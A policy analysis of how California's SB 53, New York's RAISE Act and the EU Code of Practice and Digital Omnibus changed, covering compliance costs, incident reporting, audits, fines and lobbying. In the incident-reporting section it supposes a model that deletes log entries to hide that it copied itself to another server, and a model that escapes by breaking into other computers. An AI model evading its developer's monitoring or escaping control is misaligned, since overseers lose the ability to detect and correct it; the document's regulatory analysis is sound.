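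Trade secrets raise a similar problem, because each additional person who can examine an unreleased model or its training methods makes a leak to a competitor more likely. None of the estimates includes this risk. If outside evaluation created a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a secret worth $1 billion, the expected loss would be $1 million, about as much as The Future Society's total cost estimate for a model at the EU threshold. Those odds are hypothetical, and confidentiality agreements and secure testing rooms might make the real ones much lower. Still, a developer's concern about exposure may be reasonable even if its paperwork costs little.

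Estimates for single laws also don't measure the cost of obeying several at once. If a company complied separately with three laws that each took 2,810 hours, it would spend 8,430 hours, or about $1.2 million at Rinehart's consultant rate. If one framework and one set of test results served for all three, the total might be only slightly more than 2,810 hours. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called harmonisation between jurisdictions "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers", and New York's rewrite moved in that direction. The Commission expects a single portal for reporting cyber incidents to halve the effort for most organisations. This gives some idea of the possible saving, but the portal is for data protection and cybersecurity laws and doesn't cover a frontier developer's reports under the AI Act.

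### Companies near a threshold

The Future Society's table shows how fixed costs favour large developers. The investment in the largest model is 33 times that in the smallest, but the compliance cost is less than twice as high.

Data protection law works in much the same way. In its official cost estimate for privacy risk assessments, California assumed that every covered business, whatever its size, would spend 120 hours on them in the first year. The state priced these hours at $56.40 each, the average for a mix of in-house lawyers, compliance officers and office staff, for a total of $6,768. Rinehart objected that many small businesses have no such staff and must hire consultants, which would raise the cost to $17,760. On that figure, a small firm could pay more than a large one in dollars, as well as a larger share of its revenue. Because California assumed the hours were equal and didn't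 measure them, the comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

Small firms may be more concerned about uncertainty than money. When the Commission asked small and medium-sized firms about difficulties with the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied, while 12% named a lack of resources. A firm that isn't sure whether the Act covers it has to find that out first.

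The state laws mostly avoid the problem by basing their thresholds on revenue. Even by Rinehart's highest estimate at the consultant rate, a company just above $500 million in revenue would spend less than 0.1% of it on compliance, too little to justify holding back its growth.

Because the EU's threshold depends only on training compute, the burden on smaller developers has probably grown since 2023. The Future Society compared about €981,000 in compliance costs with a €234 million investment in a model at the threshold. Chips have since become much more efficient, but the cost of lawyers and evaluators hasn't fallen to match. If a developer can now train such a model for €20 million, the same compliance cost would be nearly 5% of its budget instead of 0.42%. That would be a significant burden for a small company and a reason to stop training just below the threshold of 10^25 operations.

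## How the California and New York bills changed

The frontier safety laws of California and New York are both milder than the bills their sponsors started with. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. A legislative committee strengthened its successor, SB 53, in July 2025, but Newsom signed a weaker version that September. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and replaced nearly all of it in March 2026.

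SB 1047 was the most demanding of the bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, summarises what SB 1047 would have done. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to write guidance and auditing standards. Before training a model covered by the bill, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train such a model. The later texts have none of these requirements, although the July version of SB 53 required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

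| Part | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Above 10^26 operations and revenue over $100 million | Above 10^26 operations; main duties only with revenue over $500 million | Above 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost; some distilled models | Same as SB 53 as signed |
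| Safety framework | Safety protocol before training, including a shutdown capability | Public protocol "in specific detail" | Public framework on ten topics; developer must comply with it | Public protocol; state may read the redacted parts | Same ten topics; developer must comply |
| Testing | Developer must assess the model before release | Developer describes its tests, then publishes results and reasoning | Developer describes its assessments and publishes summaries | Developer describes its tests and keeps records that let others repeat them | Same as SB 53 as signed |
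| Outside checks | Independent audit | Yearly independent audit from 2030 | Optional; developer discloses the extent | None | Optional; developer discloses the extent |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Conditions on release | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Public report that explains the decision to release | Public report | Safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Public report; disclosure statement on file |
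| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or imminent risk | $10,000 to $1 million by severity; $10 million for repeats of the worst kind | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Starting date | Would have been January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 90 days after signature | January 2027 |

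### Audits, the release ban, fines and coverage

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, agreed to add a yearly audit by an independent firm, starting in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol, and would have listed any passages too unclear to judge compliance. The signed law does not require this audit.

The committee's staff argued for outside audits by comparing self-assessment to students grading their own exams. They also thought a legal requirement would help the market for AI auditors grow, but they accepted that there were too few qualified auditors at the time, so they gave the industry four years. The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that the audit requirement was removed in the last weeks before the vote. Because no audit was due before 2030, the removal has not yet harmed the public or saved developers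 money, and California could still restore the requirement by then.

The staff had also cited New York's RAISE Act as an example of a bill that required audits, but they were relying on an out-of-date State Senate draft. That draft required a yearly audit and a published report, and legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill in June.

Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model commits on its own. The full text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defines "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the ban covered more than public release. The attorney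 general could also ask a court to stop a violation, so the state might have blocked a release before anyone got hurt.

The rewritten act has no ban, and its clause on violations provides only for fines. Removing the ban is probably the most important cut, because the ban set a limit on danger that the developer didn't write. It is less clear how well the ban would have worked, since a judge might have had to decide within days whether an untested model was too dangerous to sell.

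New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in $30 million in about five and a half days and $3 million in about 13 hours. SB 1047 had tied its fines to the cost of training a model, at 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the lowest cost the bill covered, those percentages equal New York's original maximums of $10 million and $30 million. For a billion-dollar model, the fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

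After July, California legislators lowered the maximum fine for the worst violations but raised it for minor ones. The July text allowed a $10 million fine only for a company that had knowingly created a serious danger more than once. The signed law cut that maximum to $1 million, as the San Francisco Public Press reported. For an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as a late report, the July maximum was $10,000, and a first offender could avoid the fine by fixing the problem within 30 days. Under the signed law, the same late report can cost up to $1 million, although the fine has to reflect the severity of the violation.

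The original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The rewritten act reserves its main duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up that spends $300 million of investors' money on training a model and earns $50 million a year would have had every duty in the original act, but now has only the basic duties of a smaller developer, which don't include publishing a risk assessment.

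The revenue test also covers some companies that the cost test did not. A company with $2 billion in revenue that spends $80 million to train a model using more than 10^26 operations would not have been covered by the original act, but it has full duties under the new one. Such cases should become more common as computing gets cheaper.

### One theft under five texts

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue discovers that someone has copied the weights of its newest model, which cost $300 million to train. No one has been harmed yet. The theft is dangerous because whoever has the weights can train away the model's safeguards, as Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press.

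| Text | Must the company report now? | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, if the theft demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Attorney general | 72 hours |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Yes | Attorney general | 15 days |
| SB 53 as signed | No | Nobody, unless the theft results in death or injury; then the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering that it has |
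| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes, if the theft is demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | No | Nobody, unless the theft results in death or injury; then an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it has |

Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the company would have had until Thursday morning. Both bills required that an incident increase risk, a condition that AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows in SB 1047's definition of an incident. Theft by an unknown hacker would almost certainly meet this condition. A company might argue that the condition wasn't met if an employee had copied the weights to a laptop that the company recovered the same afternoon.

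The July version of SB 53 had no such condition. Unauthorised access to the weights counted even if nobody copied them, but the company would have had 15 days to report it. No version of either bill combined California's broader definition with New York's faster deadline.

Both final laws require a developer to report the theft of a model only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a criminal uses the stolen model three months later to make a poison that injures someone, the developer has to report the theft. But the developer may never find out that its model was used, because a thief can run it on private computers, where the developer has no logs, and the police may not know that a model was involved.

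Financial damage from a theft is even less likely to trigger a report. Suppose the thieves direct the model in a cyberattack that costs hospitals and banks $2 billion but injures nobody. The theft clause doesn't apply because there is no injury. The clause on catastrophic harm covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, and here people are supervising it. On a literal reading, the company has nothing to report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* shows that the signed law's whistleblower section has a second definition of a critical safety incident, which does include thefts that lead to property damage. The difference has no obvious reason and may be an accident of fast drafting.

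A company whose model weights have been stolen can stay silent about the theft, but California and New York both forbid materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. It would therefore take a serious legal risk by assuring customers that its weights were safe. If it has promised in its safety framework to tell the government about thefts, it has to keep that promise. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it has five days to tell the AI Office, so European officials could learn of a theft in San Francisco before Californian officials do.

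### Whether reporting begins only after harm

In March 2026 the San Francisco Public Press wrote that these edits had turned an early warning system into "post-disaster documentation". It said companies would have to report an incident only after it had led to deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. That is accurate for stolen model weights, but neither law limits all incident reporting in this way.

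California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words. Three of the four kinds require harm: theft or alteration of model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, does not require harm.

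For example, a model that writes code for its developer might delete entries from a log so that staff don't notice it has copied itself to another server. The developer has to report this if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even when nobody was in danger. It doesn't have to report the same behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. The July version of SB 53 already had the exception for tests, but legislators added the requirement of increased risk later, which narrowed this clause as well.

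The clause doesn't cover every escape. If a model broke into another company's computers without deceiving its developer, injuring anyone or doing much damage, the escape would probably fit none of the four definitions.

The 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which seems to respond to the Public Press, is of limited help because it applies only once there has been a critical safety incident. If the company in the example learned that the thieves planned an attack for the next day, the rule wouldn't apply, because the theft still wouldn't count as an incident. The rule is more useful once a stolen model has injured one person and might injure more, or when a deceptive model is still running.

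The clearest counterexample is a duty that applies even when no incident has occurred. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer in New York needs the regulator's approval for any schedule other than every three months, which California doesn't require. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous model before its release. But the summary covers only the risks of internal use, so it might not mention a theft by an outsider, and it reflects the developer's own judgement.

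The July version of SB 53 would have made these internal assessments public. The signed law instead requires developers to send them to the state in confidence, which legislators justified by saying that publication could threaten public safety. That concern is reasonable, since the assessments might describe a model's weaknesses, but confidentiality prevents independent researchers from checking the developer's reasoning.

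The Public Press could have cited another deletion to support its case. In July, the committee added a fifth kind of incident to SB 53: the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in its developer's protocol. The developer would have had to tell the attorney general within 15 days, even if it never released the model. The signed law omits this requirement, which would have given the state its earliest warning. The public can still learn about such results from the transparency report when the developer releases the model.

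The newspaper also made the original RAISE Act sound stricter than it was by describing its rule on stolen weights as unconditional. The rule applied only if a theft provided evidence of increased risk, although that condition is much easier to meet than a requirement of injury.

New York might close the gap without a new law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the new regulator to consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to report every serious theft would seem to qualify. But a company could object that the legislature deliberately replaced a definition that covered such thefts, and a court might agree.

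### What the final laws kept or added

Several provisions survived the negotiations, and a few are stronger in the final laws than in the earlier texts:

- Both states now require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and can fine them if they don't. The July version of SB 53 required a developer to write, implement and publish its protocol but didn't mention compliance among those duties.
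- Every developer with a model above 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. The July version of SB 53 exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less altogether.
- The number of casualties that makes a risk catastrophic fell from 100 to 50 in both states.
- New York kept its 72-hour deadline. The clock starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for a full investigation.
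- New York gained an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which must publish a yearly report from January 2028 and can recommend changes to the act. The original RAISE Act had no dedicated office and no power to write rules.
- California kept its protection for whistleblowers, in a narrower form.

The July version of SB 53 protected all employees, as well as contractors, board members and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. The signed law's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel and to send monthly updates on the investigation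 to the employee who made the report.

New York's final act has no equivalent protection against retaliation. An earlier draft protected employees and contractors, and would have made a company pay up to $10,000 to each employee it retaliated against. MultiState correctly lists this section among the provisions missing from the final act, but legislators removed it before the June 2025 vote, not during Governor Hochul's later negotiations.

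### How the sponsors and governors explained the changes

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for two main reasons. He thought that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He asked a group of experts to recommend rules based on evidence.

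SB 53 meets the second objection, since it mostly requires developers to explain what they do, but it doesn't meet the first. The signed law still covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its revenue threshold narrows the main duties further. Legislators acknowledged in the law's opening findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that California might then need more legislation. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

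Wiener defended the final bill at a hearing as "very light touch". He argued that safety rules also serve innovation, because a serious accident would provoke a much harsher public reaction. Woodside argued for the bill on the grounds that transparency produces evidence legislators can use to design later rules. Neither argument explains why particular clauses were removed. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Less than two weeks after the final edits, Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff couldn't say who had asked for which edit.

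New York made its changes through a procedure called a chapter amendment. The governor can wait until the end of the year to sign or veto a bill, and can use that time to negotiate with its sponsors. If they reach a deal, the governor signs the bill as the legislature passed it, and the legislature passes a second bill with the agreed changes early in the next session. The public can't see the exact wording of the changes until legislators introduce the second bill.

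Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Her memo described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment that followed repealed the entire article and replaced it with a new one. By the newspaper's count, the provisions New York took from California are about 95% identical to SB 53's text.

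New York's original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. But she didn't sign the amendment until 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The stricter original, including its release ban and $30 million fines, therefore appears to have been in force for eight days.

Hochul's stated reason was that two leading technology states would share one benchmark. New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act, told the San Francisco Public Press that industry groups had pressured the sponsors heavily during the talks and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. "We could not get them to see our point of view," he said. His office had seen the original clause on stolen weights as a way to close a loophole in California's law.

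Gounardes accepted the deal as a compromise. He was in a weak position to refuse it because Hochul could have vetoed the bill, leaving New York without the 72-hour deadline or the new office. Gounardes said he was happy with the result but would try later to fix what California's wording had left out.

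## How the European Union's rules changed

The EU changed its AI rules in two episodes that people often confuse. In the first, experts drafted the Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025. Between the second draft and the final text, the provisions on discrimination, whistleblowing and publication became weaker, while those on outside evaluation and incident reports became stronger. In the second, legislators amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties on high-risk systems but left the safety duties on frontier models almost unchanged.

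### From nineteen commitments to ten

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, December 2024) listed 19 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of March 2025 had 16, and the final safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues has ten. Much of the reduction came from merging headings. For example, outside evaluation had its own commitment in the second draft, while the final chapter covers it in an appendix that binds signatories just as firmly.

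The drafters also removed the performance indicators, a change that techUK (2025), a British industry association, highlighted in its summary of the third draft. Some indicators measured only paperwork, such as the percentage of commitments for which a company had written a procedure. Others would have been useful, including one that would have given outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request.

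Comparing the duties themselves gives a better picture than counting commitments:

| Duty | Second draft, December 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Only if the developer can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | The default, unless the model is similarly safe to an accepted one or no qualified evaluator can be found | Stronger |
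| Risks that every signatory must assess | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination | Weaker |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Stronger and clearer |
| Whistleblowing | Separate commitment on reporting channels, response times and retaliation | Examples of good practice within a measure on risk culture | Weaker |
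| Public disclosure | Framework and model reports, or similar documents, with redactions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Weaker |

### Outside evaluation and incident reports

The first draft, from November 2024, had the broadest rule on outside evaluation. It would have required developers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted by The Decoder, which pointed out that the AI Act itself did not provide for such tests. The draft listed no exceptions, but it did not define "sufficient".

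Developers told the drafters that there were too few qualified evaluators, that outside tests could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might become a system of official approval. Other participants wanted the tests to be compulsory. The drafters recorded both views in the second draft and then narrowed the rule. A developer would need outside evaluators only for risks where it couldn't show that its model was at least as safe as those already on the EU market, or where it lacked the knowledge to assess them itself. The drafters also clarified that a developer could disagree with the evaluators' advice, as long as it said so in its report to the AI Office.

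The third draft reversed some of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the safeguards as a whole had become much weaker since the first draft, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to excuse themselves from outside assessment. The final chapter also restricts these exemptions. A developer that wants to skip outside evaluation because its model is "similarly safe" must compare it with a particular reference model. A developer that can't find an evaluator must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

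The second draft and the final chapter have much the same effect on a model that is far better at finding software flaws than anything on sale, because both require outside evaluation. They differ more in borderline cases. The second draft let the developer use whatever evidence it considered sufficient to show that the model added no risk, while the final chapter requires outside evaluation unless a defined exception applies. The developer still decides first whether an exception applies, so the rule depends on the AI Office checking those decisions.

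The incident reporting rules improved more clearly. The second draft repeated the AI Act's phrase "without undue delay" and set no deadline in days. Under the final Code, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must also keep their records for five years, up from 12 months in the second draft.

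The final Code also requires developers to report more kinds of events. The second draft used the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires actual harm, and only encouraged developers to report near misses. Under that draft, developers would not have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the thief did nothing with them. The five-day rule now covers such thefts, which California and New York dropped from their laws.

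### Discrimination, whistleblowers and publication

The second draft would have required every signatory to assess five risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved discrimination to an optional list. The other four remain in the final chapter in slightly different words. Developers must also look for further systemic risks, starting from a list of examples that includes risks to non-discrimination. This is stricter than the third draft, but a developer can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk and stop assessing it.

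A reasonable argument for the change is that a developer that sells general access to a model can't see how an employer uses it to sort job applications, and the AI Act has separate high-risk duties for the company that makes the hiring tool. But the EU then postponed those duties to December 2027. Until then, neither the Code's compulsory list nor the high-risk rules require anyone to test a hiring tool for bias, although ordinary discrimination and data protection law still applies.

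The drafters first restated the main whistleblowing duties in an existing EU directive. Companies with more than 50 employees would have to set up confidential channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The third draft reduced this to a promise not to retaliate and a yearly reminder of any AI Office mailbox for whistleblower reports. The final chapter mentions whistleblower protection only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

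The directive applies to breaches of the AI Act whether or not the Code repeats it, so the loss is smaller than it looks. But a commitment in the Code could have given more protection to staff outside Europe. It is doubtful how far an EU directive protects an engineer employed in San Francisco, who may have to rely on the narrower protection in SB 53.

The publication requirements became weaker at each stage. After developers complained that publishing their model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act, the second draft let them remove sensitive commercial information or publish a model card instead. The final chapter requires them to publish only summaries, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They don't have to publish even a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. However, California's SB 53 now requires the largest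 developers to publish a framework and a transparency report, so Europeans can still read much of what the Code lets companies keep private.

### Access to the drafters

On 30 April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused technology companies of weakening the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with people involved in the drafting, some of them anonymous, and on lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments.

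The groups have good evidence of unequal access. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs who led the drafting. The reported guest list included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations could attend only the working groups and plenary meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. They could speak only if they had a slot, and there was no chat. Sources told the investigators that the organisers never circulated minutes of the developers' workshops, despite promising to. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

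In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers, but a small workshop with the chairs probably gives a participant more influence than a vote on questions in a crowded online meeting. Developers also had to explain to the drafters what was technically possible, which is a good reason to hold separate workshops but not to keep the minutes from everyone else.

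The change to discrimination is the clearest sign of influence on the text. Google and Microsoft had both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make it an optional risk, and the third draft did so. The investigators also found concessions on copyright, where firm duties became requirements to make "reasonable efforts". One of their sources, who worked on AI governance for a nonprofit, said developers had also resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". This weaker resistance may help explain why the evaluation rule was later strengthened again. The groups published more than two months before the final chapter, so their conclusions about the Code apply to the third draft.

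They also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The French firm Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they can be a political problem. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. The consultants didn't write the Code, but their summaries could affect which of the hundreds of comments the drafters noticed. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter in June to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

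The European Commission did not answer the investigators' questions before they published. When it released the third draft, it had presented the process as open, saying that everyone in the plenary could join the working-group discussions and that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models. In the same announcement, it offered dedicated workshops to developers and governments, so it had disclosed the separate channel and evidently considered it compatible with an open process.

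The Code also came under political pressure. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised it, Commissioner Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". Euronews reported that the US government's mission to the EU later sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

### What the drafters said about their choices

The chairs and vice-chairs presented themselves as independent experts whom the AI Office had chosen partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. After most commitments in the second draft, they added a note explaining what they had changed and who had asked for it. In several notes, including those on outside evaluation and publication, they credited developers. In others they credited participants who wanted more protection, such as those who asked them to spell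 out the whistleblowing rules. The notes support the campaigners' view that developers influenced the text, but they also show that other participants did too.

The drafters also assumed, as Prović noted, that the Code's safety duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies. This matters for the industry's complaint about cost, because a detailed process that suits a handful of very rich developers may not suit fifty smaller ones. In the second draft, the drafters warned that if the number of companies turned out to be larger, they might need tiers that put most of the duties on the riskiest models. By the third draft, they thought information from the AI Office confirmed their assumption.

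If cheaper computing brings many more companies above the EU's threshold, the drafters' reasoning supports changing the rules for the smaller companies among them. That would strengthen Google's argument that the threshold is out of date, but it would not justify lighter duties for Google, which would be in the top tier under any sensible system.

### The leverage of a signature

Shortly before the Code came out, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was giving in to companies it didn't need to please. They wrote that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, while about a thousand other participants had not.

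Nemitz and Oueslati objected that some officials measured the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, which let a company threaten not to sign unless the text was weakened. But a company that refuses still has to obey the AI Act, and they noted that proving compliance by other means takes extensive effort. They also urged the Commission to use its power to approve the Code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. They believed this would make the Code the official measure of compliance even for companies that hadn't signed.

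By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Mistral committed within weeks of joining the chief executives' call for a two-year pause. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the Code's copyright provisions overreach.

Meta was the only large American developer to refuse the whole Code. It said the text created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. This criticism had merit on outside evaluation. But Meta had announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final, so its objections to particular clauses can't be the whole explanation.

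Nemitz and Oueslati don't document the exclusive access they describe or say which clauses it changed. Despite any late pressure, the final chapter kept the most contested safety duty, the clauses on outside evaluation that developers had resisted.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 and needed it in force before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. Governments agreed on their negotiating position on 13 March and the Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

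The adopted regulation, by the European Union, changed the following dates and left others alone:

| Duty | Old date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
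| National test environments for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| General-purpose models released since August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement against model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Legislators shortened the six-month grace period that the Commission had proposed for marking AI-generated content, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

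The Omnibus also narrowed some high-risk duties. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products such as toys and medical devices, the Commission can waive an AI Act requirement if the law on that product already gives equal or better protection. Requiring equivalent protection lets legislators merge rules without weakening safeguards, but whether these last two changes work will depend on detailed rules that the Commission still has to write.

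### Articles 51 to 55, and the change to Article 56

The Omnibus does not amend Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the rules for models with systemic risk, including the threshold and the safety duties. Its list of changes goes from Article 50, on labelling AI content, to Article 56, on codes of practice. It also leaves unchanged Articles 88 to 94, which give the Commission its powers over model developers, and Article 101, which sets fines for those developers.

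The amendment to Article 56 removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity, a power that Nemitz and Oueslati wanted it to use. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Legislators explained that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect.

Meta benefits most from this change among the large developers, because it refused to sign the Code and the Commission has lost one way of extending the Code to non-signatories. The practical effect is uncertain, since the Commission had never used its power to give a code general validity and nobody knows exactly what that would have required of a non-signatory. Article 56 still allows the Commission to write binding common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but it would first have to reverse its August 2025 judgment that this one is adequate.

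Another amendment adds a little to model developers' duties. When a company builds a high-risk system on another developer's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. The amended clause names AI models explicitly, and breaking it can now lead to a fine. It will apply with the other high-risk duties from December 2027. Developers may also now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a model.

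### More power for the AI Office

Under the original Act, the AI Office supervised general-purpose models while national authorities supervised most systems built on them. The Omnibus makes the AI Office the only supervisor of a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its model. If OpenAI sold its own hiring tool across the EU, it would deal with one regulator instead of up to 27. The AI Office also takes over supervision of AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control, courts and banks.

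This role allows the AI Office to inspect a company's premises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can also order access to a system, appoint outside experts to examine it, and charge a company that broke the rules for the cost of the investigation. If a company obstructs an inspection, the Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, that would be up to about $274,000 a day.

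These powers concern products, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, and the Commission's separate powers over the models are unchanged. A week before the Omnibus took effect, the Commission adopted procedural rules for certain AI Act cases (the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026)). Given the date, the rules were probably meant for cases against model developers. By October, the Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

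The AI Office now supervises frontier models, many of the products built on them, and AI in the largest platforms, and it needs enough staff to do so. Legislators wrote that it must have adequate resources, including permanent staff with technical expertise, but they made this subject to the normal budget process, so the requirement itself provides no money. If the office's staff doesn't grow, the Omnibus could weaken oversight of frontier models even though it left their developers' duties unchanged.

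### What industry asked for and what it got

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the high-risk duties to fixed dates | DIGITALEUROPE | Adopted |
| Replace the fundamental-rights assessment with the data protection one | DIGITALEUROPE | Partly adopted: companies can reuse sections, but both assessments remain |
| Abolish the Commission's power to write substitute standards | DIGITALEUROPE | Not adopted |
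| End regulators' access to source code | DIGITALEUROPE | Not adopted; the AI Office gained access for the high-risk systems it supervises |
| Exempt general-purpose models already on the market | DIGITALEUROPE | Not adopted |
| Raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 operations | Google | Not adopted |
| Pause the rules on general-purpose models until August 2028 | Meta | Not adopted |

Industry got its main request on high-risk systems, but none of the three requests that would have removed or delayed duties for frontier models.

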